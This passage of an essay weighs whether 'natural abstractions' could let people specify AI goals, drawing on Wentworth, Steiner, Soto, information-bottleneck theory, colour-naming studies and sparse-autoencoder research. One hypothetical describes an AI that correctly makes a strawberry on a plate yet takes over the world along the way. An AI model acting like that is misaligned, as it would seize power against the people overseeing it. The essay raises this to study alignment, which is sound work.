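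Wentworth and Lorell also sketch how the idea might extend to rigid objects. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so its shape and the path of one particle are enough to work out the paths of all the others. "Teacup" could then refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and "free fall" to a cluster of similar motions. They say the sketch has large gaps and, for example, doesn't yet cover adjectives.

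Research on child development gives the proponents some support. Older theories held that children learn words quickly because they have knowledge and constraints specific to language. Samuelson and McMurray write in *What does it take to learn a word* that more recent work converges on general learning processes tuned to richly structured input. The more structured the things children see and hear are, the less structure their brains have to supply. But these processes are still human, so a machine might not narrow down the candidates the same way.

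### An index instead of a definition

Wentworth thinks alignment needs the natural abstraction hypothesis to supply only a discrete list. If the set of natural abstractions is discrete and doesn't depend on anyone's values, and human concepts come from that set, people can define their concepts precisely without a detailed model of human values. They only need to give the index of the entry they mean on a known list.

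An index can be very short, since picking one entry from a list of a million takes only 20 bits, or twenty yes-or-no answers. The description used to pick an entry can also be slightly inaccurate if there are gaps between the entries, because it will still be closest to the right one. The agency managing the woodland would only have to describe trees well enough to distinguish them from everything else on the list.

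People can point to an entry on the list without knowing everything about it. Wentworth observes that when people saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned a new fact about trees and didn't conclude that the things they had been calling trees were something else. An AI could likewise keep learning about trees after people had told it which concept they meant.

A good index would still not be enough to make an AI safe. One reply in the same discussion gives the example of an AI with a perfect specification of a strawberry on a plate. The AI would produce the strawberry on a plate, but the specification would not stop it from taking over the world and knocking over some vases in the process. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the entries on the list as inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. How much people care about each one is a separate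 matter.

The gaps between entries in the list prevent confusion between a tree and something almost exactly like a tree, but not among a tree, its species and the whole forest.

### What would count against the claim

The defender who replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* named a lack of convergence as one of the standard results that would falsify the hypothesis. Systems would fail to converge if they used different abstractions despite having fairly general capabilities and mostly the same environment. Their goals and constraints could differ. Evidence that agents use a continuum of abstractions would also count against the hypothesis.

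Similar behaviour would not be enough to confirm convergence. According to a reply to a question about *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the claim is about the structures systems use internally, and two systems can make exactly the same predictions with very different internal structures.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes experiments for each part of the hypothesis. To test abstractability, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether a short summary captures all the information that matters far away. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognise those summaries as their own concepts. To test convergence, they would train AI systems in an environment whose abstractions they already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the systems. The ultimate test would use an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm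 that finds the abstractions in any environment and presents them in a standard form. The hypothesis would fail if the algorithm, applied to the real world, didn't produce concepts that people recognised.

A follow-up experiment applied the abstractability test to a randomly connected network of variables. Two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about three to ten dimensions of information, depending on how they are counted. This was encouraging for abstractability but revealed little about human concepts, because people don't have concepts for the parts of random networks.

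*Abstractions are not Natural* objects that defenders agree many systems have different abstractions but don't treat this as evidence against the hypothesis. Exempting weak and narrow agents does make failures easy to explain away, since defenders can always say that a system without the expected concept wasn't general enough. A fair test would have to measure a system's generality before looking at its concepts, for example by the range of tasks it can do.

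Wentworth's current work approaches the hypothesis from two directions, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls "territory-first" and "mind-first". Territory-first research looks for properties of physical systems that make particular abstractions suit them. One result is the Telephone Theorem. Very roughly, information passing through many stages is lost unless nearly every stage preserves it almost perfectly. Mind-first research looks inside trained networks for regularities in how they represent patterns in the world. Wentworth considers the mind-first side much less well understood. Even on the territory side, he says, researchers can learn a lot from natural latents about what information agents need to pass around, but much less about how to represent it.

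*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* identifies three possible reasons for minds to favour a concept: it translates reliably into other minds' models, the structure of the environment makes it useful, or many different training processes tend to produce it. Ideally, all three explanations would be developed and shown to pick out the same concepts, which according to the essay would be strong evidence that those concepts are natural. So far, the natural latent theorems support the translation explanation, and partial results such as the Telephone Theorem support the environment explanation. The training explanation rests on an intuition that, by the essay's own account, may be wrong. One commenter doubts that the training explanation will lead to human concepts at all, because people rearrange how their concepts fit together to suit the context, and a network's fixed structures may not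 be flexible enough to match.

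## The case that choosing the level brings the value problem back

Defenders of the shared menu can accept that it holds concepts at several levels of detail, since people could still pick out the one they mean. Sceptics give several different reasons to doubt that this is easy. Some of their arguments show only that people must supply extra information, which brings back the value-specification problem only if that information is about what people value.

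### Too many concepts of human values

In 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued that too many natural abstractions can be a problem, as can too few. If human values weren't a natural abstraction, people couldn't be confident that they and an AI meant the same thing by "human values". But people talk about one another in many vocabularies and use "human values" for more than one concept. Steiner thinks that if any of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are.

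In the discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), one commenter pointed out that what people pursue is often very different from what they proclaim as their values. Another replied that an AI good at predicting people would have concepts of both, because people use their proclaimed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. Such an AI would also benefit from a concept of what people would value if they were more coherent and thought harder, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes.

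A smoker might buy cigarettes every day and say that she values her health above everything, but after long reflection she would decide that an occasional cigarette was worth the risk. An AI could serve her values by delivering, hiding, or rationing her cigarettes. Each policy follows from a concept of her values that helps predict what she will do or say.

Steiner concludes that if there are many similar natural abstractions, the structure of the world provides most, but not almost all, of what is needed to specify a goal. People would then need to be more careful about the examples they use to define the goal, and have higher standards for telling good results from bad.

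The gap between "most" and "almost all" can be tiny when measured in bits. Suppose defining a concept from scratch would take a million bits, and the menu cuts the candidates to about a thousand. People then need to supply only about ten bits, or 0.001% of the total. Steiner's argument shows that these bits are missing, but they needn't be about values. If the agency wants to know whether "tree" includes large shrubs, it can ask a botanist. But whether to serve what the smoker does, says or would endorse is an ethical question, so in her case the missing bits are about values. The argument is therefore much stronger for "human values" than for "tree".

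*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more learning algorithms favour it, weighted by how efficiently they learn, and if it is simple to express in an efficient description of the world. AI systems would mostly use the most natural of the competing concepts, leaving fewer serious candidates.

However, the most natural concept may not be the one people meant. The essay's guess is that the most natural concept of values is a minimal core of them, rather than the set we would be happy for a powerful system to optimise. One commenter objected that this sounds like an obstacle, although the essay concludes that it is a minor one. In the wood, an individual tree may be easier to learn about than an ecosystem, but that is no reason to think the agency meant individual trees.

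Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a target other than "human values". One commenter on Steiner's essay thought it would be enough for natural abstractions to work for a limited technical task, which the AI would carry out without weird side effects before shutting down safely. This requires much less, but what counts as a side effect still depends somewhat on what people care about. For example, everything an AI does moves air molecules, and nobody would count that as a side effect.

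### Useful for predicting what?

In *Why Does Generalization Work?* (2024), Soto asks what makes a concept natural. He considers the microstates of a room, which are all the possible exact arrangements of its particles. A concept such as pressure sorts these microstates into buckets, one for each value of the pressure. Pressure is easy to work out from temperature and helps predict whether a human can survive in the room, but these facts justify the sorting only to someone who already has access to temperature or cares about human survival. Temperature and survival are also ways of sorting microstates, so Soto concludes that nobody can show why pressure matters from the microstates alone.

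He thinks this explains why the world seems so regular to us. People can easily track pressure, and it can easily kill them, because the pattern that makes up a living human shares a lot of information with the pattern we call pressure. The exact position of an electron is hard to track, but it is extremely unlikely to affect whether someone lives or dies. A very different observer might find rich patterns in what looks to us like noise.

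Pressure helps to predict many other things, regardless of which of them anyone cares about. Soto thinks this doesn't show that pressure is natural, because for any way of sorting the microstates, one can construct just as many other sortings that it helps to predict.

A toy example makes the point clearer. Take four equally likely microstates, numbered 1 to 4. There are three ways to sort them into two pairs:

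- {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- {1, 3} and {2, 4}
- {1, 4} and {2, 3}

Knowing which pair contains the true microstate under one sorting perfectly predicts that sorting but gives no information about the other two, so all three tie. The same symmetry holds with more microstates, because renumbering equally likely microstates can turn any sorting into any other with the same bucket sizes. So if every possible sorting counts equally as a thing to predict, pressure does no better than a random sorting with the same bucket sizes.

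Real observers don't treat every grouping equally. A commenter on Soto's essay argues that arbitrary groupings take more physical resources to use. Defining "red" as a scattered set of wavelengths, such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres, would require more precise measurements and more bits than defining it as a band from roughly 600 to 800, and bits take physical resources. If we divide the spectrum from 400 to 800 nanometres into 400 steps, it takes about 16 bits to specify one continuous band, but about 395 bits to specify an arbitrary half of the steps. One could imagine an observer to whom the scattered wavelengths looked like neighbours, but the commenter asks why anyone would see them that way.

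Another commenter appeals to Yudkowsky's view that good categories surround dense clusters of things with similar properties. Soto points out that someone must first choose the properties, as with the clusters of irises. The commenter accepts that this is an open problem, but observes that ordinary categories tend to support reliable predictions. For example, if every cow you have seen had four legs and lived around the year 2000, you can expect future cows to have four legs, but you shouldn't expect them to live around 2000.

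These replies give good reasons to ignore scattered colours and other jumbles. They don't help much with choosing a level, because trees, species and forests all have short descriptions and support reliable predictions.

### Averaging over observers and goals

Soto suggested a possible repair in his notes on the conversation with Wentworth. We could average over all observers and goals, or over some class of them, and call a concept natural if it is a good summary for most of them. One way to write this is

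N(A) = Σ w(o) · U(A, o)

Here U(A, o) is how useful concept A is to an observer o with particular goals, w(o) is that observer's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Soto expected that deciding how to take the average would be tricky. He also thought the definition wouldn't be much use if observers had very different abstractions, so the important question is how much their abstractions converge in practice.

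Suppose only two people use a wood, an inspector who looks for trees that might fall on the path and a botanist who studies which species are dying out. The scores in the table are invented.

| Concept | Usefulness to the inspector | Usefulness to the botanist |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tree | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Species | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Left half of a tree | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The left half of a tree ranks last under any weights because it is the least useful concept to both people. The individual tree ranks above the species if the inspector gets more than about 46% of the weight, and below it otherwise. So averaging can rule out bad concepts without anyone settling the weights, which supports the idea of a shared menu. But the ranking of the levels depends on the weights, so whoever chooses the weights may also be choosing the level.

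The agency could solve this by giving all the weight to itself. But it would then need to know how useful each level was for its own purposes, which is the information it lacked.

Soto's argument establishes that naturalness depends on some observers' senses or goals, and Wentworth agreed about the senses. But it doesn't establish that naturalness depends on the intended values in particular. A squirrel, a forester and a robot that cuts timber have very different goals, but all have reason to keep track of trees. Soto expects observers to converge to some extent, though he is uncertain, and his intuition is that his argument won't hinder Wentworth's plan in practice. When a commenter asked him for a concrete universe in which two kinds of complex pattern exist in the same matter without noticing each other, Soto could describe what such a model would need, but he didn't have one.

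Agents that learn before they know their final goals, like the players in Wentworth's game, in effect spread the weights over many possible goals. But the more widely they spread them, the less the average can be used to infer what a particular agency wants.

### Whether a gas is a fair example

A commenter on the same conversation argued that Wentworth's main example, a gas, is misleading. Once chaos has scrambled the molecular details, a gas has exactly one natural description, its pressure, volume and temperature. There are no useful levels between that description and the individual molecules, so almost any goal involving the gas depends on it. A more realistic system may have a huge number of equally valid natural abstractions, covering different things at many levels of detail. An agent with limited resources would learn only the tiny fraction that helped with its own goals, so two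 agents capable of learning the same concepts might end up with different ones.

Even a gas has intermediate levels of detail before it settles. If the air at the top of a sealed box a metre high starts warmer than the air at the bottom, the difference can last for an hour or more. Someone predicting the next minute would want to know the temperature at each height, while someone predicting next week would need only the overall energy, volume and number of molecules. The useful level depends on how far ahead someone wants to predict, which depends on their goals. But the same level could suit two people with opposite goals, such as one who wanted the top of the box warm in a minute and one who wanted it cold.

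The commenter also thought Wentworth had treated two different abilities as one. A general intelligence can develop any natural abstraction it needs to understand the world. Understanding a concept that another agent already uses may be much harder, because the concept can depend on many simpler ones and the other agent's goal is unknown. An AI might understand the wood very well at every level of detail but still struggle to work out which level the agency meant.

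Wentworth responds to worries about complexity by arguing that we don't get to choose which concepts fit a system. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he says he used to think evolved systems were too complex to understand deeply, but changed his mind partly because of research on the proteins that switch genes on and off. Random mutations can easily make almost any of these proteins regulate any other, but the networks found in real organisms don't look random, and people can understand much of their structure. In his view, a system often looks hopelessly complex because someone has picked the wrong concepts without first studying it.

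This is a good reason to expect natural concepts even in messy systems. But it doesn't reduce the number of levels, because a biologist can find understandable structure in a single protein, a network of genes and a whole cell.

Wentworth also argues that a target can be approximate, provided that it is approximately right everywhere. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and V(x) how good it is according to the stated goal, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If an AI chooses the outcome x that is best according to V, while x* is the outcome that is really best, then

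U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The AI's choice can be worse than the best outcome by at most 2ε, however hard it optimises. The loss can become serious when V is not even roughly right in some situations. In Wentworth's example, planners judge a Soviet nail factory by the number of nails it makes, so it produces masses of thumbtacks that are useless as nails.

If the agency and its AI disagree only about whether a few large shrubs are trees, Wentworth's guarantee may well apply. It is much less likely to apply if the AI protects individual trees but the agency meant it to protect the whole ecosystem. The AI might take nearly the same actions under either goal in an ordinary year, but very different ones when the bark beetles arrive.

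### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

The critics have so far granted that the right concept is among the natural abstractions, but some of them think the concepts people care about most may be missing. The commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* who had this worry about love and humour adds that building such concepts into an AI wouldn't be enough, because the way our values change as we learn and reflect also depends on how our minds work.

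Yudkowsky made a related distinction in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because such concepts are purely predictive. He expects less agreement between AIs and humans on concepts about what one can do with things, and much less on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's internal workings. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing like effort, and might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

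It can be hard to tell which concepts are reflective. One person in the discussion listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another disagreed about marriage, because after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had.

The best reply is that a concept can depend on human minds and still be useful for predicting humans. A commenter on Soto's conversation doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal, but expected an AI to learn it if modelling human behaviour was important enough. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's comment, another person made the same argument about human values. An AI that predicts people well needs an efficient model of their goals, even if its own are completely different.

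Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien an AI's concepts will be. He thinks that in an extreme version of that case, even following instructions would fail, because the AI couldn't faithfully represent what the words meant. In an earlier discussion, he gave at least an 85% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about. He was more uncertain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

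If the objection succeeds, the hopeful case fails at its first two steps, before anyone has to choose a level. Trees and species are at the predictive end of Yudkowsky's scale, but the intended level is not. It is a fact about the people who run the agency, so an AI would have to learn it by studying or asking them.

### Two agencies and identical woods

Suppose two agencies look after identical woods, and each tells its AI to "protect the forest". One agency exists to save rare species and the other to prevent floods, so the intended level is the species for the first and total tree cover for the second. Neither AI could discover the right level by studying the trees, however clever it was, because the woods are identical and only the agencies' goals differ.

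So the critics are right that the intended level depends on the intended values, but it may depend on only a small part of them. One sentence from each agency's founding charter would be enough to tell the two apart, even if neither charter explained how to weigh a rare yew against a safe footpath.

Critics can answer that the sentence also needs interpreting. "Save rare species" might mean keeping a few yews alive somewhere or preserving the genetic variety among yews. Any further explanation would use more concepts, which could also have several levels. The menu has saved the agency a great deal of work if two or three explanations are enough. But if every explanation needs another, the agency is in the same position as Yudkowsky's wisher outside the burning building, who could always add another condition and still get the wrong result.

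The outcome turns on four disagreements:

1. **Whether the levels are few and separate.** Defenders expect gaps between natural abstractions, while Steiner thinks they could form a continuum.
2. **What a wrong level costs.** If neighbouring levels lead to nearly the same actions in every situation, a near miss is harmless. If they come apart under strong optimisation, a small mistake about the level could be disastrous.
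3. **Whether examples can single out the right level.** Pointing at a yew could indicate that tree, its species or the wood around it. More examples might narrow this down, or they might fit several levels equally well.
4. **Whether people can select the level without first stating their values.** An AI might be able to infer it from what people say and do, or by asking a few questions. Critics suspect that any reliable method would need most of the values it was supposed to replace.

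## Are the levels few and separate, or a continuum?

Wentworth expects gaps between natural abstractions, but a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his 2021 project post, suggests that the gaps might close when a summary has to leave out useful information. A summary that contains everything useful about a system may be too big for a person or an AI to reason with, and the commenter suspected that values matter most in deciding what to drop. The best lossy compression depends on which losses someone minds, while the best lossless compression is the same for everyone. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, mention MP3 files, which keep the parts of a sound that matter most to the human ear. A file made for bats would need to keep different parts.

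Suppose a forester records three facts about every tree: whether it is a conifer, whether it has beetles and whether it leans over the path. If the facts are independent and each is true of half the trees, a lossless record needs three bits per tree, whatever its purpose. If there is room for only one bit per tree, someone fighting beetles should record whether it has beetles, while someone looking after the path should record whether it leans over the path.

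The commenter also asked how much of the information that matters far away can be captured in *n* bits, and how that amount changes as *n* grows. The curve might be self-similar, with the same gradual structure at every scale, or it might have distinct regimes.

Wentworth replied that people can use coarser or finer concepts, such as seventeen kinds of snow, but each finer concept is still unambiguous, even if people define it in slightly different ways. If he is right, each concept is well defined, but that doesn't determine which one someone wants. A ski resort that told a machine to "make snow" would still have to say which of the seventeen kinds it meant. How hard that is depends partly on how many similar concepts there are to choose from.

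In another discussion, one participant expected real agents to end up with a fractal of natural latents, most of which people would want to ignore. The reply was that latents spread over more of the world are more likely to matter. Features shared by all cats matter wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome matters only near that cat, so most agents can ignore it unless they expect to meet that cat often. This ranks latents roughly by importance, but it doesn't show that the levels are separate, since a fractal could be ranked the same way and still have no gaps.

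### Trading detail for error

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory makes the commenter's curve precise. Let X be the thing to summarise and T the summary. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that T reveals about X. A distortion function d(X,T) gives the cost of having only T when the truth is X. The curve is then

R(D) = min I(X;T), subject to an average distortion of at most D

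The curve always bends the same way and never jumps, so distinct levels can only appear as sharp bends.

Suppose the heights of the trees in a plantation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 metres. Each extra bit per tree can at best halve the typical error, to 2 metres, then 1 metre, then 50 centimetres, so there is no natural place to stop. In a second plantation, half the trees are about 2 metres tall and half about 20 metres, give or take 10 centimetres. The first bit cuts the typical error from 9 metres to 10 centimetres, and the second only to about 5 centimetres. Here "young or old" is a distinct level, and most people who cared about height would find it useful.

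The theory does not specify the distortion function. Someone who cared only about differences of a few centimetres, perhaps to study growth, would get nothing useful from the first bit in the second plantation.

### The information bottleneck

In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced a related method, the information bottleneck. As *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes it, the method compresses one variable, X, into a rough set of categories while preserving as much information as possible about another variable, Y. The best summary T minimises

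I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β is how many bits of memory one bit of information about Y is worth. The best summary keeps nothing when β is 1 or less, and keeps more detail as β grows.

The earlier illustration with leaves is simple enough to solve exactly. A leaf reveals 2 bits about the genus, 3 more about the species and 5 more about the individual tree. Let X be the traits of the leaf in someone's hand. Let Y be the next leaf they will look at, with a label showing whether it comes from the same tree, another tree of the same species or another species. Both leaves belong to one genus. The next leaf comes from the same species with probability *s*, and from the very same tree with probability *t*. Different species match in their species traits only by chance, and different trees match in their individual traits only by chance. On average, then, each bit about the species gives *s* bits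 about Y, and each further bit about the tree gives *t* bits. If T keeps *a* bits about the genus, *b* further bits about the species and *c* further bits about the tree, the quantity to minimise is

a(1 − β) + b(1 − sβ) + c(1 − tβ)

Each bracket becomes negative at a particular value of β. As β rises past that value, the best summary switches from ignoring the corresponding traits completely to keeping them all. The summary starts to include the species at β = 1/s and the individual tree at β = 1/t.

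The table gives invented probabilities for three people. The inspector usually comes back to the same tree, the botanist compares different trees of one species, and the surveyor compares species.

| Person | *s* | *t* | Species appears at β = | Individual tree appears at β = | Best level at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.25 | Individual tree |
| Botanist | 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | Never | Species |
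| Surveyor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | Genus |

The levels in this wood are few and separate, which supports Wentworth. But three people with the same leaf and the same β should use three different levels, because each wants to predict something different. Choosing what to predict (Y) means choosing what matters, and that choice determines where each level begins and whether it appears at all.

The sharp steps also depend on all three species traits changing together at the boundary between species. If every trait had its own boundary, with some traits shared by a few neighbouring trees and others by half the wood, there could be ten thresholds instead of three. With thousands of such traits, the best summary would grow almost continuously.

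### Thresholds in real data

*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) shows more generally that, under certain conditions, a new threshold occurs at β = 1/ρ², where ρ is the strongest correlation between X and Y that the summary has not yet captured. (In the wood, ρ² for the species traits is *s*.) At each threshold, the old summary stops being the best, and the new best summary distinguishes something that the old one lumped together.

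Wu and Fischer tested this on images of handwritten digits from four classes, some deliberately mislabeled. Their method found three thresholds. As β rose, the networks learned the classes in order from the cleanest labels to the noisiest, although one class appeared earlier than the theory predicted. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with a fifth of the labels wrong, the method predicted nine thresholds, several of which matched visible jumps in the networks' accuracy. But between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, the amount of information in the summary rose continuously.

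Wu and Fischer conjecture that the number of thresholds is at most one less than the number of classes. The photographs are sorted into ten classes, so they would have at most nine thresholds, but people chose those classes. If the six animal classes had been labeled "animal" and the four vehicle classes "vehicle", the same photographs would have at most one threshold under the conjecture. So the experiment is good evidence that sharp levels exist for a given Y, but it can't show that the photographs have nine levels independent of the labels.

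### Why some systems have distinct levels

Some systems seem to have levels that suit many different purposes, and physicists can explain why. In a gas, the molecules' movements change extremely fast, while the few quantities useful for prediction change slowly or not at all, with a wide gap between the two speeds.

Schmitt and colleagues apply the information bottleneck to such systems, with X as the present state and Y as a later state. They prove that when the timescales are well separated, the best compressed summary consists of the slow variables, as older methods assume.

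A wide gap in timescales creates a wide gap in β. Suppose several independent quantities each follow a bell curve, and each one's correlation with its own past fades exponentially over a lifetime τ. Wu and Fischer quote a formula for bell curves which implies that the best forecast for a time *t* ahead begins to include a quantity when β reaches e^(2t/τ). The table applies this to a 30-day forecast, using invented lifetimes.

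| Lifetimes of the quantities | Each one enters the forecast at β = |
|---|---|
| 1 day, 1 year, 100 years | 10²⁶, 1.18, 1.002 |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 days | 403, 20, 4.5, 2.1, 1.5 |

The first row could describe the dampness of the leaves, the number of beetles and the mix of species. For any β between 1.18 and 10²⁶, the forecast should include the last two and ignore the dampness. Forecasters with very different needs would therefore track the same two quantities for any β from about 3 to a million, even if some looked a week ahead and others six months. In the second row, a modest change in β or in the length of the forecast changes which quantities the forecast should include.

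In both rows, the precision with which a forecaster should record each quantity still rises smoothly with β. Two forecasters can agree that they need to count beetles but disagree about how carefully to count them.

Methods that reduce a system to its slow variables succeed only if its timescales are separate, according to *A computational method to extract macroscopic variables and their dynamics* (Froyland, Gottwald and Hammerlindl, 2013). Schmitt and colleagues list the climate, ecosystems and disordered materials among the systems whose timescales often aren't separate, because many connected processes run at overlapping speeds. This makes it harder to find distinct levels in a wood, where insects, fungi, shrubs and oaks all affect one another over days, seasons and centuries.

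A system can have good summaries without having obvious stopping points between them. Schmitt and colleagues also applied their method to satellite films of the atmosphere and microscope videos of bacterial colonies, where the timescales weren't clearly separate, and still found a few variables with a sensible physical or biological meaning.

### Names for colours

Colour is a hard test for the idea of separate levels because the spectrum has no visible gaps. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with similar data for American English. A fuller version of the study appeared the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

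In Zaslavsky and colleagues' model, a speaker with a slightly fuzzy impression of a colour picks a word, and a listener tries to recover the colour from that word. A good vocabulary takes few bits but lets the listener guess accurately. For each language, they found the β whose theoretically best vocabulary came closest to the real one. They tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating how often speakers need each colour. The languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under an earlier model of efficient naming. The distance between the real and the theoretical categories, where 0 means identical, was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier model.

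As β rises in this model, new colour categories appear at definite points. But small changes in β can produce very different vocabularies, which implies that these points are close together. The boundaries between categories are also soft. In *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018), Zaslavsky and colleagues report that the best vocabularies often leave large regions of colour without a consistent name, as real languages do. They say their results capture ideas both from the theory that colour vocabularies grow in stages and from accounts of more continuous change.

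So people share a trade-off, and languages fall at different points along it. This is good evidence that efficient minds don't divide up colour arbitrarily, but much weaker evidence for a few separate levels. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated the analysis and found that languages cluster at the simple end of the curve, but researchers have offered several explanations for this, including industrialisation and what people need to talk about.

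Zaslavsky and colleagues' model uses how often speakers need each colour as an input. Their estimates varied between languages, but they used one average for all of them to keep the model simple. A later paper by the same group is titled *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need*.

The separateness of colour categories may come from language. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game that required telling colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended crucially on the messages being discrete. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour categories are a general property of discrete communication and don't require human biology. This supports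 convergence between people and machines, but it also means a gap between two words needn't reflect a gap in the world, or even in the speaker's concepts.

The approach works beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that Dutch and French names for containers are close to optimal, and derived a hierarchy of animal categories from the same principle. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists similar results for personal pronouns and for grammatical markers of number and tense. Animals are a closer match for trees than colours are, because species differ in many traits at once, which leaves clearer gaps between them.

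### Do language models settle at the same level?

If there were only a few levels, people and AI systems should often end up at the same ones. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name the same 330 colours in English. No model matched English speakers perfectly, though Gemini 2.0 and one version of Gemma 3 came close. Many used a simpler colour-naming system than English speakers do, and two had categories that resembled those of other languages instead of English.

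Imel and Zaslavsky then tested whether models prefer efficient categories even when they can't copy a human language. They gave four of the better models made-up colour words, assigned at random. They described each colour only as a list of numerical "features", without saying that these were colours. After seeing some examples, each model labelled all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. In a similar experiment with people, the vocabularies had become more regular and more like real languages.

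The models' vocabularies also approached the theoretical optimum after roughly four rounds. Only Gemini reproduced the full range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three ended up with simple systems. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the task may demand an unusual ability to learn from examples, since the 14-word version included 84 examples.

These results are better evidence that vocabularies converge on the curve than that they converge on a particular level. Many of the vocabularies grew more complex as they approached the curve, then slowly became simpler while staying close to it. If a few levels were strongly preferred, one might expect the vocabularies to stop changing sooner, although a vocabulary can only lose whole words.

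In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared people and more than 40 language models on everyday concepts. They combined data from three classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They then clustered each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. At the best layer, agreement between these clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did much worse on finer distinctions, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin, with most correlations with human judgements below 0.2.

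This looks like agreement at a coarse level and disagreement at a finer one. But Shani and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance to match the number of categories people had used. The experiment therefore shows that models roughly share human categories once someone has fixed the level, but not whether they would choose that level themselves.

Shani and colleagues also scored the categories by adding the number of bits the categories need to the spread of items within each one. The models' clusters scored better than human categories at every number of clusters tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively and people keep more nuance. The comparison favours the models because the clustering method is designed to reduce this kind of spread. The models' scores were not clearly related to their performance on a broad test of knowledge.

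People therefore look almost optimal in the colour studies and wasteful in this one. The studies cover different concepts and also define a good summary differently. Zaslavsky and colleagues measure how well a listener can recover a colour. Shani and colleagues note that they have no outside variable Y, so they reward categories whose members are similar. People may keep "wasteful" detail because they use their concepts for other things, such as working out causes, so whether a level looks efficient depends on what one thinks the concept is for.

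### Looking for basic units inside a network

To retarget an AI's search, engineers would have to find the right concept inside the AI. One popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity at each moment as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An entry might respond to mathematical text or to Albert Einstein. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and some hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true basic concepts.

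Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a set of concepts that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight dictionaries on the small language model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and also used two existing dictionaries for a larger model, Gemma 2.

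Their first method moves an entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then describes the network's activity better, the entry contains something that dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which has 768 entries. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries therefore leave some things out, and aren't just coarser descriptions of the same things.

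Their second method trains a small dictionary on the entries of a large one, to see whether those entries have parts. The entry for Einstein broke down into entries related to scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The small dictionary accounted for about 55% of the variation among the large one's 49,152 entries. As a check, a language model read descriptions of an entry's parts and tried to pick the right entry out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

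Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of different sizes offer different levels of detail and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. Critics of the shared menu would predict almost exactly this. The recommendation is also close to how the information bottleneck sets the level of detail, with the task corresponding to Y.

Their figures show roughly how the error falls as the dictionary grows. Seven successive doublings in size cut it by 18%, 15%, 14%, 10%, 9%, 9% and 6%, with no size after which extra entries suddenly stopped helping. However, an average over everything a network represents could hide sharp steps. If "tree" splits into species at one size and "bird" at another, the total error could fall smoothly even though each concept has only a few levels.

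The tool may also be partly responsible, because sparse autoencoders are trained to use few entries at a time. A large dictionary may therefore learn one entry for "blue square" instead of separate entries for "blue" and "square". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported redundant entries and entries with several hidden meanings. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, left out the largest dictionaries and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are strong evidence that this tool can't find a privileged level, but only moderate evidence that networks don't have one.

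### Physics as a patchwork

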